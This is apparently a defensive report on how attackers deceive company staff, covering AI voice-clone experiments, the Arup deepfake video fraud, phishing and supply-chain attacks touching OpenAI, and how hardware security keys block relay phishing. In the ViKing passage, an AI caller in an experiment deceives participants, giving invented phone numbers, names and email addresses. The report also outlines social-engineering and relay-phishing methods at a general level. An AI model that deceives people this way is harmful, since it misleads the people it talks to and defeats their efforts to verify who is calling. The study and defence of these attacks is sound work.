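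ViKing used generic voices, not clones, and they were not very convincing. When the researchers revealed afterwards that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges, though hindsight may have inflated that figure. People who found the voice more realistic were more likely to disclose the secret, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

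These percentages may not hold for real employees, because the participants were playing a role. Their job was to help callers, and revealing the invented secrets harmed nobody, so someone who would never reveal their own password might have revealed a fictitious one. On the other hand, participants knew they were in an experiment, and most had heard a warning minutes earlier, which may have made them more cautious. One participant worked for an IT company that never gives out its chief executive's direct number, but still gave out the fictitious one. ViKing also used a language model from 2023. Some participants recognized it as an AI by its slow replies and interruptions, and a current system would probably do better.

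### From a clip to a manager's call

A volunteer in a listening test knows that some of the clips are fake and only has to listen for flaws, whereas an employee who answers a call that seems to come from their manager expects it to be genuine and is thinking about the request. The phone line may also hide small defects in the voice, and it is awkward to ask a senior colleague to prove who they are.

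Some of the differences help the employee. López-Jareño's team made at least three versions of each clone and kept the best, while a live caller gets one attempt at each sentence. The employee can also ask questions that even a caller with a perfect voice may be unable to answer, such as what happened at Monday's meeting. ViKing succeeded less often in longer calls, perhaps because people had time to become suspicious, but people who disclosed the secret quickly also ended the call sooner.

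### Checking through a separate channel

Training employees to recognise fake voices by ear would not help much. Players in Müller and Choong's study learned the right answer after every clip, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20 rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their judgments.

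The warnings in the ViKing experiment worked much better. They were about what to protect, not how to recognise a synthetic voice. In the most heavily warned group, the 40 people who kept the secret all either refused or put the caller off. Across the four groups, 48 people put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer accept a familiar voice or face as genuine without verification. That verification needs a separate channel, because cloning a person's voice does not let an attacker answer that person's phone. The employee ends the call and contacts the supposed caller through a number or account that the company already has on file.

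Contact details used to verify a caller should not come from the caller. When a participant asked ViKing for its phone number, it said it understood the need for verification and gave a made-up number. It gave another participant an invented name, job title and email address.

Calling back works no matter how good the clone is. Because it takes time, a company will probably want to require it only for sensitive requests, such as resetting a login or granting access. If the rule applies to everyone, an employee can follow it without seeming to accuse the boss of fraud. Calling back fails if the attacker also controls the second channel, for instance through a colleague's hijacked chat account. It is also hard to do when a caller tells the help desk they have lost their phone.

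## What happened at Arup and in other deepfake frauds against companies?

In January 2024, fraudsters used a fake video meeting to persuade an employee of the engineering company Arup to send them HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The employee had the authority to make the payments, and Arup says nobody broke into its systems. The case did not involve a stolen login, but it is good evidence that a deepfake can help persuade someone to misuse their authority. In 2026, criminals stole logins from companies by phone, but there is little evidence that they cloned anyone's voice.

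### Fifteen transfers

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office received an email about a secret transaction, Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’*. The email appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what seemed to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Police said the people on the screen reassured the employee because they looked and sounded like colleagues the employee recognised, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*.

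The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The employee then received more instructions by instant message and, within a week, made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging about HK$13 million each. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office in Britain, as Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*. The police received a report on 29 January.

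Police told The Standard that, besides the meeting, the fraudsters used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff to make the story more believable. The video seems to have mattered most when the employee doubted the email, and after that text messages were enough to continue the deception.

### What the police and Arup have confirmed

The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer that the Secretary for Security gave to the city's legislature in June 2024. It puts the loss at about HK$200 million but does not name the company. The Financial Times identified Arup in May 2024, and Arup then confirmed that it had reported a fraud to the police and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Arup declined to confirm the amount, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, so the HK$200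 million figure comes from the police.

The police said in February 2024 that the videos in the Arup case were recordings and that there was no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The government repeated this in June, but people often retell the case as if the employee had talked with live deepfakes. The fraudsters had taken public video and audio of the people they imitated and could work on the fakes for as long as they liked. Arup's loss is therefore not evidence that a swapped face can fool someone in a live conversation. A question that needed an answer might have exposed the recording, but employees tend not to interrupt their bosses, as one of the police officers on the case pointed out.

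The published accounts don't make clear how many people on the call were fake, so "several fake colleagues" is safer than any exact number. Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who briefed reporters, said everyone except the victim was fake. But the police also said the fraudsters had told other employees to attend, and that the invitation was for a meeting of four to six staff. The June account mentions only the finance chief's image and voice. Perhaps the other employees never joined, or saw the recording on separate calls.

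Police had made no arrests in the Arup case by May 2024 and were still investigating in June. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, a written answer from December 2024, mentions 27 arrests in a different deepfake case, involving a syndicate that used fake online romances to sell cryptocurrency investments. No arrest for the Arup fraud appears to have become public since then.

### Rare, but sometimes very large

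Frauds like Arup's make up a tiny share of the fraud cases that police record. Hong Kong's police, who have counted deepfake cases separately since 2023, received three from January to November 2024. Figures in the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* imply about 44,500 deception cases of all kinds in the city that year, with losses of about HK$9.2 billion. The three deepfake cases involved roughly HK$560 million, most of it in the case of the romance syndicate, many of whose targets were outside Hong Kong.

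Other counts can differ greatly from police figures. The legislator whose question prompted the June answer cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. The police received one case in that quarter, which was Arup's. The study may have counted something else, such as fake faces submitted to automated identity checks. Police figures miss frauds that companies keep quiet about and those whose victims never learn that a voice was synthetic. But each case they include is a specific complaint or investigation, so they are easier to interpret than a percentage rise from an unknown starting point.

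Police said the biggest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. The fraudsters used a deepfake to pose as someone the victim knew and redirected transfers of virtual assets.

Large frauds don't always need a deepfake. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (2026) reports that the chief executive of a Singapore-based company transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. That is more than Arup lost, and the outlet's summary of the case mentions no fake voice or video. In both cases, a senior person seemed to be asking for a payment towards a confidential deal, which gave the victim a reason not to discuss it with colleagues. It is hard to know how much the fake faces contributed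 to the Arup fraud.

### Other companies, other results

The best-known cases differ in what the attackers faked, what they wanted and how good the evidence is that they used AI.

| Case | What the attackers faked | What they wanted | Result | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Video meeting with the finance chief and colleagues | Money | HK$200 million lost | Strong: police and company |
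| Trading company in Hong Kong, May 2024 | Video meeting with the finance chief | Money | Nearly HK$4 million lost | Fairly strong: police |
| WPP, reported May 2024 | Video meeting with senior executives | Money and personal details | Failed | Moderate: company's account |
| Ferrari, reported July 2024 | Chief executive's voice on a call | Money | Failed | Moderate: unnamed sources |
| Wiz, reported October 2024 | Chief executive's voice in a message | Credentials | Failed | Moderate: chief executive's account |
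| Financial firms, summer 2026 | IT help desk | Credentials and session tokens | At least one breach | Weak |

The fraud against the trading company came four months after Arup's and followed nearly the same pattern. An employee received a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief at the British head office, then spent almost 30 minutes in a video conference. Police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The employee sent the money to a single account. The fraud succeeded even though the Hong Kong police had publicised the Arup case in February.

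Fraudsters targeting the advertising company WPP set up a WhatsApp account with the chief executive's photo and used it to arrange a video meeting. The Guardian reported that they used a voice clone and YouTube footage in the meeting, and posed as the chief executive in its text chat. They tried to get the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business, so that they could obtain money and personal details. The attempt failed. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, which explains little about how they detected the fraud.

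According to Bloomberg, a Ferrari executive received messages from an unfamiliar number, supposedly from chief executive Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. Someone then phoned the executive, imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Unlike the recording at Arup, this caller could respond, so the executive needed a question whose answer wasn't public.

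Only the attempt on Wiz, a cloud security company, sought employees' logins. Assaf Rappaport, its chief executive, told a technology conference that dozens of employees had received a voice message imitating him. The attackers had apparently cloned his voice from a public talk. Rappaport gets nervous on stage and sounds different there, and employees noticed that the message didn't sound like his everyday voice. Experiments have found that knowing a speaker's voice gives little consistent benefit in detecting clones, so Wiz may have been lucky that its chief executive sounds different on stage. Sending the message to dozens of people also gave more of them a chance to raise the alarm, although the attackers might have needed only one to comply.

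### The calls to financial firms in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a criminal group phoned employees of some of the largest financial firms in the United States and tried to take over their accounts. Google's analysts, who call the group UNC6671, had described its methods in May. In *Welcome to BlackFile* (2026), Larsen, McLellan and colleagues explain that the callers posed as the target company's IT staff and directed employees to a fake login page. The page passed the login on to the real site and kept the resulting session token, a technique called relay phishing. The group then copied company files and demanded a ransom for them.

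*Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Citadel and Two Sigma among the targets. *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026) puts the total at more than 200 firms and describes fake login sites aimed at employees of many of them. A fake site with a company's name on it shows that the group planned to attack that company, but not that anyone there gave up a password.

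Several firms said the attacks had failed. Two Sigma said it had no indication of any impact on its data or systems, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig denied a breach. When Stanciuc wrote on 7 August, no breach had been confirmed. Two weeks later, Apollo disclosed in a letter that attackers had reached its cloud platforms for four days in July and taken names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, according to The Next Web's *Apollo blames social engineering for a four-day breach in July*. OODA Loop's *Personal Information Exposed in Apollo Global Data Breach* describes Apollo as the only confirmed victim among the targets at that point, and says the breach "appears linked" to the group. The actual number of breaches may be higher, because companies can take weeks to discover and disclose an intrusion, and some paid ransoms without being publicly named.

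Many readers will have heard of these attacks as AI voice cloning. That description seems to come largely from an article by Parmar, Burton and Natarajan (2026), *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks*, whose unnamed sources said that the attackers used voice phishing. The article explains voice phishing as using technology to mimic voices, although the term also covers an ordinary person lying on the phone. It isn't clear whether the sources described cloned voices or the reporters were explaining an unfamiliar term. InvestmentNews' *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (2026) cited that reporting and stated as fact that the hackers used AI voice cloning.

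*Don't Take the Bait*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that attackers targeting hedge funds and asset managers used synthetic copies of senior executives' voices, but gives no source. The claim may be based on clients' confidential reports, or on attacks by someone other than UNC6671.

Google's more detailed account suggests the opposite. Larsen and colleagues say the group typically hired people to make the calls, and they don't mention cloned voices. A clone would also have added little to this deception, because few employees of a large company know what everyone on the IT help desk sounds like, so any confident stranger can pose as one of them. Some of the group's follow-up ransom emails contained mistakes that Google took as a sign of human writing. This doesn't rule out AI elsewhere in the campaign, for example in researching employees, but the calls are poor evidence for what voice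 cloning can do.

They are much better evidence that a phone call, whoever is calling, can defeat common forms of multi-factor authentication. The group received more than $10 million in Bitcoin between January and May 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*. Google derived that figure from payments to 18 digital wallets, so it is more reliable than most estimates of criminal income.

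### Stealing money and stealing access

In about a week, the Arup fraudsters took more than twice as much from one company as UNC6671 is known to have collected from all its victims in five months. Money is easier to steal this way because the victim can make the transfers itself, so the thieves never need to log in to anything. This is consistent with Arup's statement that none of its internal systems were compromised.

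UNC6671, by contrast, had to find files worth taking, copy them out and then persuade the company to pay. Its ransom demands usually began at $1 million to $3 million, and it often accepted 50% to 75% less. An intruder who wants an AI developer's model weights also has to find the files and copy them out while the company guards them, and can't get them by asking the finance department.

Some requests at an AI developer do resemble the one at Arup. An employee might have permission to add someone to a code repository, approve a change to a program or register a colleague's new laptop. If an attacker convincingly imitates a manager and asks for one of these things, the employee can do it through their own genuine login. A hardware security key would not prevent this, because it only verifies the employee's identity.

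Stealing know-how is even more like stealing money by bank transfer, because the theft is complete once a researcher has explained an unpublished training method to a fake manager on a video call. But the Arup fraudsters' method would work poorly here, since recorded video can be used to give orders, but not to respond in a technical discussion. An attacker would need a live deepfake and enough knowledge of the work to sound like the manager.

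Model weights are harder to steal with this kind of request. An employee can't read them out on a call, and an instruction to copy terabytes of them to an outside server is much stranger than an instruction to pay for a confidential acquisition. A developer also has few ordinary reasons to send its best model to an unfamiliar address, so it can block such transfers altogether, whereas a company can't block all payments because it has to pay its suppliers.

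### Which controls would have stopped the Arup fraud

The Arup employee exposed the fraud by contacting head office after the fifteenth transfer. Making the same check a week earlier, before the first transfer, would have prevented it. Hong Kong's police advise people to confirm transfer requests by phone, and a company can require this for any payment to a new account.

The police also suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head, or testing them on something they should know. A recording would have failed either test, and the Ferrari executive's question worked against a live caller. But these tests only work if a junior employee is willing to challenge someone who appears to be very senior.

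Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions (two-party authorisation) could also have stopped the payments. The approvals Arup required at the time aren't public. The second person would have had to verify the request independently rather than rely on the deceived employee, who believed the finance chief wanted the payment. The fraudsters had approached several members of staff, so they might also have tried to deceive the approver.

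A waiting period for new payees would have limited the loss even if everyone believed the story. The money went out in 15 payments to five accounts over several days. If Arup had held the first payment to each account for a day or two while someone at head office reviewed it, the company might have lost little or no money.

The attacks on financial firms call for different defences at the login. Google recommends hardware security keys or passkeys (a related kind of login that also works only with the genuine site). The callers had already worked this advice into their story, often claiming that the employee urgently needed to switch to a passkey. A company introducing better logins therefore needs to tell staff in advance how the change will happen and that nobody will phone them about it.

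*Hackers Are Calling* (2026), advice to financial companies from the law firm Goodwin, recommends verifying requests to reset a login as rigorously as wire transfers. Most companies already accept that a large payment needs a phone call and a second signature. The same standard makes sense at an AI developer for anything that gives a person or device new access to research or models, because a newly registered laptop can be worth more to an attacker than HK$200 million.

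## Who has tried to deceive the staff of AI developers, and what did they get?

No one is publicly known to have obtained model weights by deceiving an AI developer's staff. The emails and phone calls aimed directly at staff failed, except at Google, where attackers reached a database of business contacts. In 2026, attackers got much closer to something valuable at OpenAI by putting malicious code in free software that the company uses. In one case, they had first spent two weeks deceiving a programmer who didn't work at OpenAI. There is little evidence that attackers used AI for any of this deception.

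### Emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, a source that OpenAI considered credible warned the company that hackers were sending spear phishing emails to some of its employees, at their work and personal addresses. The group, SweetSpecter, had previously targeted political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). OpenAI suspected that the group was based in China. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) notes that the Chinese government has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking.

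The hackers posed as ChatGPT users with a problem and attached a file that supposedly documented it. Anyone who opened the file would have seen a list of error messages while a malicious program installed itself in the background. The program could take screenshots, copy files and run commands, so the hackers would have controlled the computer without needing the employee's password.

OpenAI's security controls stopped the messages before they reached work accounts. A company's mail filter doesn't protect personal accounts, and OpenAI called the attempts a failure without explaining what happened to the messages sent there. Because employees never received the messages sent to their work accounts, we can't tell from those messages how readily they would have believed the story.

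OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that shared the group's infrastructure. Their users had asked which themes would interest government employees, what to call an attachment so that filters wouldn't block it, and how to vary a job-recruitment message. They also asked technical questions, mostly about software flaws. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT gave the group no abilities it couldn't have found elsewhere. None of the requests OpenAI published concerned its own staff, so it is unclear whether the group used AI for the emails it sent them. Using the target's own product was careless, because OpenAI could read the requests and close the accounts, which it couldn't have done if the group had used an open-weight model.

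### Two weeks spent on one programmer

The most successful deception on record in this area took place outside any AI developer. Axios (unrelated to the news outlet) is a free software library that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, many of them automatic. Its maintainers can publish new versions, so anyone who takes over a maintainer's account can put code onto a great many machines.

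In mid-March 2026, hackers began targeting the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account at length. The hackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. Supposed colleagues shared LinkedIn posts in its channels, and its profiles appeared to belong to the company's team and to other maintainers of free software. The hackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, where several people seemed to be present. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. Assuming this was related to Teams, he installed the missing item, which gave the hackers control of the computer.

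They then took his credentials for npm, the public service that distributes JavaScript libraries. Two-factor authentication helps little at that point, because a program running on the victim's computer can use sessions the victim has already logged in to.

The same hackers had approached other maintainers, and The Hacker News names at least six who weren't deceived. Pelle Wessman accepted an invitation to record a podcast, but refused to run an app that the fake recording site offered him. The hackers then asked him to type in a command, and when he refused that too, they erased the conversations and disappeared. Jean Burellier declined a fake Teams update and suggested rescheduling the call, and the hackers removed him from their Slack workspaces.

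One success among seven known targets is not a reliable success rate, because people who refused have a reason to talk about it, while someone whose computer the hackers still control may not know it. But the refusals show a defence that works without anyone recognising a fake face or voice. Wessman and Burellier wouldn't install software during a call with people they didn't know, and the hackers couldn't persuade them to.

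### Three hours of poisoned code

The hackers published a poisoned version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second one, for people using an older line of the software, about 40 minutes later. By then, outsiders had noticed the first and begun posting warnings, which the hackers deleted using Saayman's account. According to Datadog Security Labs, another maintainer was the first to respond but couldn't shut the hackers out because the hijacked account had higher permissions. That maintainer contacted npm, which removed the poisoned versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

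Computers usually download Axios about 1.8 million times in three hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. It is unclear how many machines ran the malicious code. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Huntress found signs of it on 135 machines, but Huntress could only count those it was able to examine.

OpenAI also ran the poisoned version of Axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process that helps sign the company's Mac applications downloaded and executed it. Signing uses a certificate to show that a program comes from its stated maker. The process had access to the certificate for the ChatGPT desktop app, two versions of the programming tool Codex, and OpenAI's browser, Atlas. A thief with a copy of the certificate could have made a malicious program look like one of OpenAI's.

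OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and the order of steps in the process. The company replaced the certificate anyway, and Mac users had until 8 May to update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or intellectual property, or altered its software.

This did not require anyone to deceive an OpenAI employee. OpenAI blamed its own configuration, which did not tie the process to one exact version of a component and set no minimum age for new packages. npm removed the malicious versions within three hours, so a minimum age of one day would have kept them out.

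### Who was behind it, and did they use AI?

Within a day, Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and that the attack's infrastructure overlapped with the group's earlier servers and network connections. This evidence is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on guessing at a motive.

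The group had mostly targeted cryptocurrency founders, developers and investors. *The Axios Maintainer Post-Mortem Confirms UNC1069's Playbook*, a post by a Google analyst, describes the move to maintainers of free software as new. Cryptocurrency thieves had no obvious reason to target OpenAI, which was probably one of many companies that happened to run the code. An attacker who had chosen OpenAI in advance might have gained more from the same access.

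The role of AI is uncertain. Saayman wrote that the hackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness, which could mean a deepfake or just a copied name and photograph. The group's earlier attacks make a deepfake plausible. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a victim at a financial technology company who reported seeing what looked like a deepfake of another company's chief executive on a fake Zoom call. Investigators from Google's Mandiant found no evidence to confirm this. They know that the group has used AI tools to edit images or videos for its deceptions, and Google's Gemini model to research targets and develop software.

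In this kind of attack, a deepfake would only have to fool the victim briefly. The Hacker News reported that in similar attacks, an error message appeared seconds after the victim joined the call. The supposed fault was often in the sound, which would also give the people on screen an excuse not to answer questions. At Arup, by comparison, the recorded deepfake of the finance chief had to hold an employee's attention through most of a meeting.

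The group did most of its persuading before the call, through two weeks of messages and a carefully prepared Slack workspace. This took effort but no extraordinary technical skill. Inman and Hernandez found unfinished parts in one of the group's programs and took them as a sign that some of its developers were less skilled than those of other North Korean groups.

### What two infected devices exposed

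About six weeks after the Axios attack, malicious code in TanStack, another popular JavaScript library, infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. Nobody appears to have deceived either of them with a message or a call. But malware can do the same things on a device however it got there, so OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) is the best public evidence of what an attacker might reach by persuading two of its employees to run a file.

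The malware got into some of the internal code repositories the two employees could open and copied what OpenAI calls limited credential material. Those repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS and iOS, and the company lists its Android signing keys as affected too. OpenAI didn't say whether any of these were stolen, but it treated them all as exposed, re-signed its applications and required Mac users to update again by 12 June. It found no theft of other code, no misuse of the stolen credentials and no sign that the attackers went further.

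Limits on access helped, because the malware could only reach repositories the two employees could open. OpenAI also responded quickly by isolating the devices, ending the employees' sessions, replacing every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricting the release of new code. But the malware's known purpose was to collect credentials from any machine it infected. It may have left the rest of the code alone because its makers hadn't designed it to look for anything else. A person or an AI agent directing the intrusion could have read the code and decided what to take.

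After Axios, OpenAI had started to require a minimum age for new packages, along with other checks, but the two infected devices didn't yet have the new settings. OpenAI says these would have blocked the download. Six weeks is a short time to reconfigure every device in a large company, and an attacker who tries many devices at once only needs to reach one that hasn't been updated.

### Phishing that reached business records

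Phishing by text message and by phone led to two thefts in 2025, one from a supplier of OpenAI and one from Google, but neither gave the thieves access to a model.

Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. OpenAI received a copy of the data on 25 November and informed the public the next day.

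The stolen data covered some developers who build on OpenAI's models and a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no passwords, keys, session tokens or chats. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. As the company warned, the records are mainly useful for more phishing, because a stranger could write to real customers with correct details about their accounts.

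The theft from Google was similar. In June 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6040 copied data from one of the company's systems on Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. The group usually phoned employees, posed as IT support and persuaded them to give a malicious program access to their company's Salesforce data. Google disclosed the theft that August. It said the system held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses, and that the thieves took basic and largely public information, such as business names and contact details, before Google cut off their access. Callers posing as IT support hardly need a cloned voice, and Google didn't report the use of one.

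Customer records are easier to reach than research because sales staff and outside services need them every day. A company can't restrict access to them as tightly as it can for a model.

### Posing as an Anthropic employee

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how China-linked hackers, whom it calls TA419, impersonated a senior Anthropic employee. In February 2026 they used that identity to write to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank about the military's use of Anthropic's models. Markovic (2026) reported in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that from 8 July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

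The first emails invited people to join a committee or contribute to a report, and contained no malicious link. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The page was set up for relay phishing, as in the attacks on financial firms, and the hackers could watch each login as it happened. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Proofpoint recommended passkeys and other phishing-resistant logins, and advised people to verify unexpected approaches through a separate channel.

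One target, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university research centre, told Reuters that an invitation he received in Parker's name felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor. The attackers targeted fewer than ten people, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune. None of these press reports identifies anyone who lost an account or mentions the use of AI in the attack.

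TA419 targeted policy experts rather than an AI developer's staff, but its campaign could make an attack on such staff easier because policy experts correspond with them. A message from an expert's real, hijacked account would be much harder to doubt than one from a stranger. UNC1069 has already used this method in the cryptocurrency business, approaching the financial technology victim through an executive's hijacked Telegram account.

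### Scams that only borrow a brand

Most phishing that mentions an AI company does not target its employees. Microsoft described several such campaigns from the first half of 2026, and stressed that none involved a breach of the companies being impersonated. One campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day, telling people to update their payment details for ChatGPT, and collected their card numbers. Another told people at more than 2,000 organisations that their Claude accounts had broken the rules, and probably led them to a relay phishing page for Microsoft logins.

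These campaigns are far larger than any of the attacks on developers, so they will account for almost all of the "AI-related phishing" in published statistics. A rise in those figures doesn't show that anyone is targeting developers' staff more often.

One of the scams, however, could plausibly catch an AI researcher, because staff of AI developers have more reason than most people to search for the weights of a rival's new model. In April 2026, within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone set up a fake GitHub page for it, with DeepSeek's logo and the model's real test results. The downloads contained a program that steals saved passwords and similar data. Four days later, when Microsoft searched Bing and Google for the model's weights on GitHub, the fake page was the first result on Bing, and the page and its copies were three of the top four results on Google.

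### What the attackers reached

The deepest known access to OpenAI's code involved no deception. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into an internal code repository and then reported the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500 through its programme for outsiders who find such flaws.

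Zhang's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* summarises the Wall Street Journal's more detailed account. With help from Claude, the researchers broke into the server of an outside company that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum, and found tokens that proved the identity of the forum's users. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through ChatGPT, the researchers could read files in OpenAI's main code repository. People familiar with the repository said it holds the company's algorithmic secrets but no model weights. OpenAI described the access as limited reading of code changes and of data about its private repositories. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive material.

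| Case | Who fell for a deception | Evidence of AI in the attack | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Nobody known | ChatGPT used for research and drafting, not clearly for this attack | Nothing known |
| Google's Salesforce system, 2025 | Probably a Google employee | None reported | Business contact details |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Probably staff of the supplier | None reported | Names, email addresses and account details of OpenAI's customers |
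| Axios, March 2026 | An outside maintainer | Possible deepfake, unconfirmed | A process with access to a signing certificate |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Nobody at OpenAI | None reported | Credentials from internal code repositories |
| TA419, February and July 2026 | Nobody known | None reported | Nothing known at any AI developer |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | Nobody | Strong: Claude wrote the attack code | OpenAI's main code repository |

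Phishing of employees and suppliers produced contact details, while the attacks that reached code or signing material came through software and services that OpenAI trusted. Phishing may be worse at reaching code, but the attackers also wanted different things. The thieves who phoned companies about Salesforce wanted customer records for extortion, and they got some. A caller with the same skill who wanted code might have tried to register a new laptop for an engineer instead.

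Similarly, the absence of stolen weights is weak evidence that developers guard them well. UNC1069 wanted money, the TanStack malware collected credentials, TA419 seems to have wanted information about policy, and Hacktron was looking for flaws to report. SweetSpecter may have been after OpenAI's technology, but its emails never got past the work email filter. As far as is publicly known, nobody has deceived an employee and then seriously tried to steal the weights.

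### Cases nobody has disclosed

There are signs that this record is missing some undisclosed attacks. Morris (2024) reported in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that an attack OpenAI had not made public came to light in July 2024. According to Zhang, OpenAI disclosed further incidents in September 2026 that it had previously kept private, along with a new disclosure policy.

The following month, OpenAI announced that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees were not surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Whoever planted the device was willing to take a greater risk than sending a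 phishing email.

Most of these cases involve OpenAI, and much of the detail comes from its own statements. OpenAI may appear so often only because it publishes more than its competitors. The lack of similar accounts from Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral is not evidence that nobody has deceived their employees.

Disclosure also depends on what the attackers take. OpenAI had to explain the Axios and TanStack incidents because millions of people might need to update their apps, and the Mixpanel theft because it involved customers' personal details. If someone talked a researcher into sharing an unpublished training method, no customer would need to act, and the company might never find out.

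## How do hardware security keys stop phishing, and how strong is the evidence?

A hardware security key stops phishing by giving each website a different proof of identity, so anything a fake site obtains from the key won't work on the real one. This design is a better reason for confidence than the field evidence, which is consistent but weaker than it sounds. In the clearest case, which Cloudflare (2022) described within weeks, three of the internet company's employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attacker still couldn't log in.

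### Registration and login

A security key uses pairs of very large numbers. It signs messages with one number in each pair, the private key. The other number, the public key, can be used to check a signature but not to produce one. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard usually called WebAuthn, sets out how browsers, websites and security keys use these pairs.

An employee registers the device once with each site. The device makes a new key pair for that site, keeps the private key inside and sends the public key to the site, which stores it with the employee's account. An employer can also register the device before mailing it to the employee.

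After that, every login follows the same steps:

1. The site sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a private key registered for that address.
4. If it finds one, and the employee touches the device, it signs a message that covers both the challenge and the address.
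5. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored. If the signature is valid, the site logs the employee in and gives the browser a session token.

The challenge prevents anyone from recording a login and replaying it later, and the address stops phishing. The touch shows that a person is present, which makes it harder for a malicious program to use the device unnoticed. Touching the device doesn't check the site, and the employee doesn't have to check it either.

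### An employee who is completely deceived

Suppose a company's real login page is at login.example.com, and an attacker builds an exact copy at login-example.com. A flawless email leads an employee to the copy, where they type their password. The attacker immediately enters the password at the real site, which sends back a challenge. The attacker passes the challenge to the fake page, which prompts the employee for their security key, and the employee touches it.

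The browser is connected to login-example.com, so it sends that address to the device, which has no private key for it. The fake page can't request the real site's key instead, because the browser refuses requests for an address the page doesn't belong to. Even if the attacker first persuaded the employee to register the device with the fake site, the device would create a new, unrelated key pair, and the real site would reject its signatures. The attacker therefore can't log in to the real site, even with the correct password.

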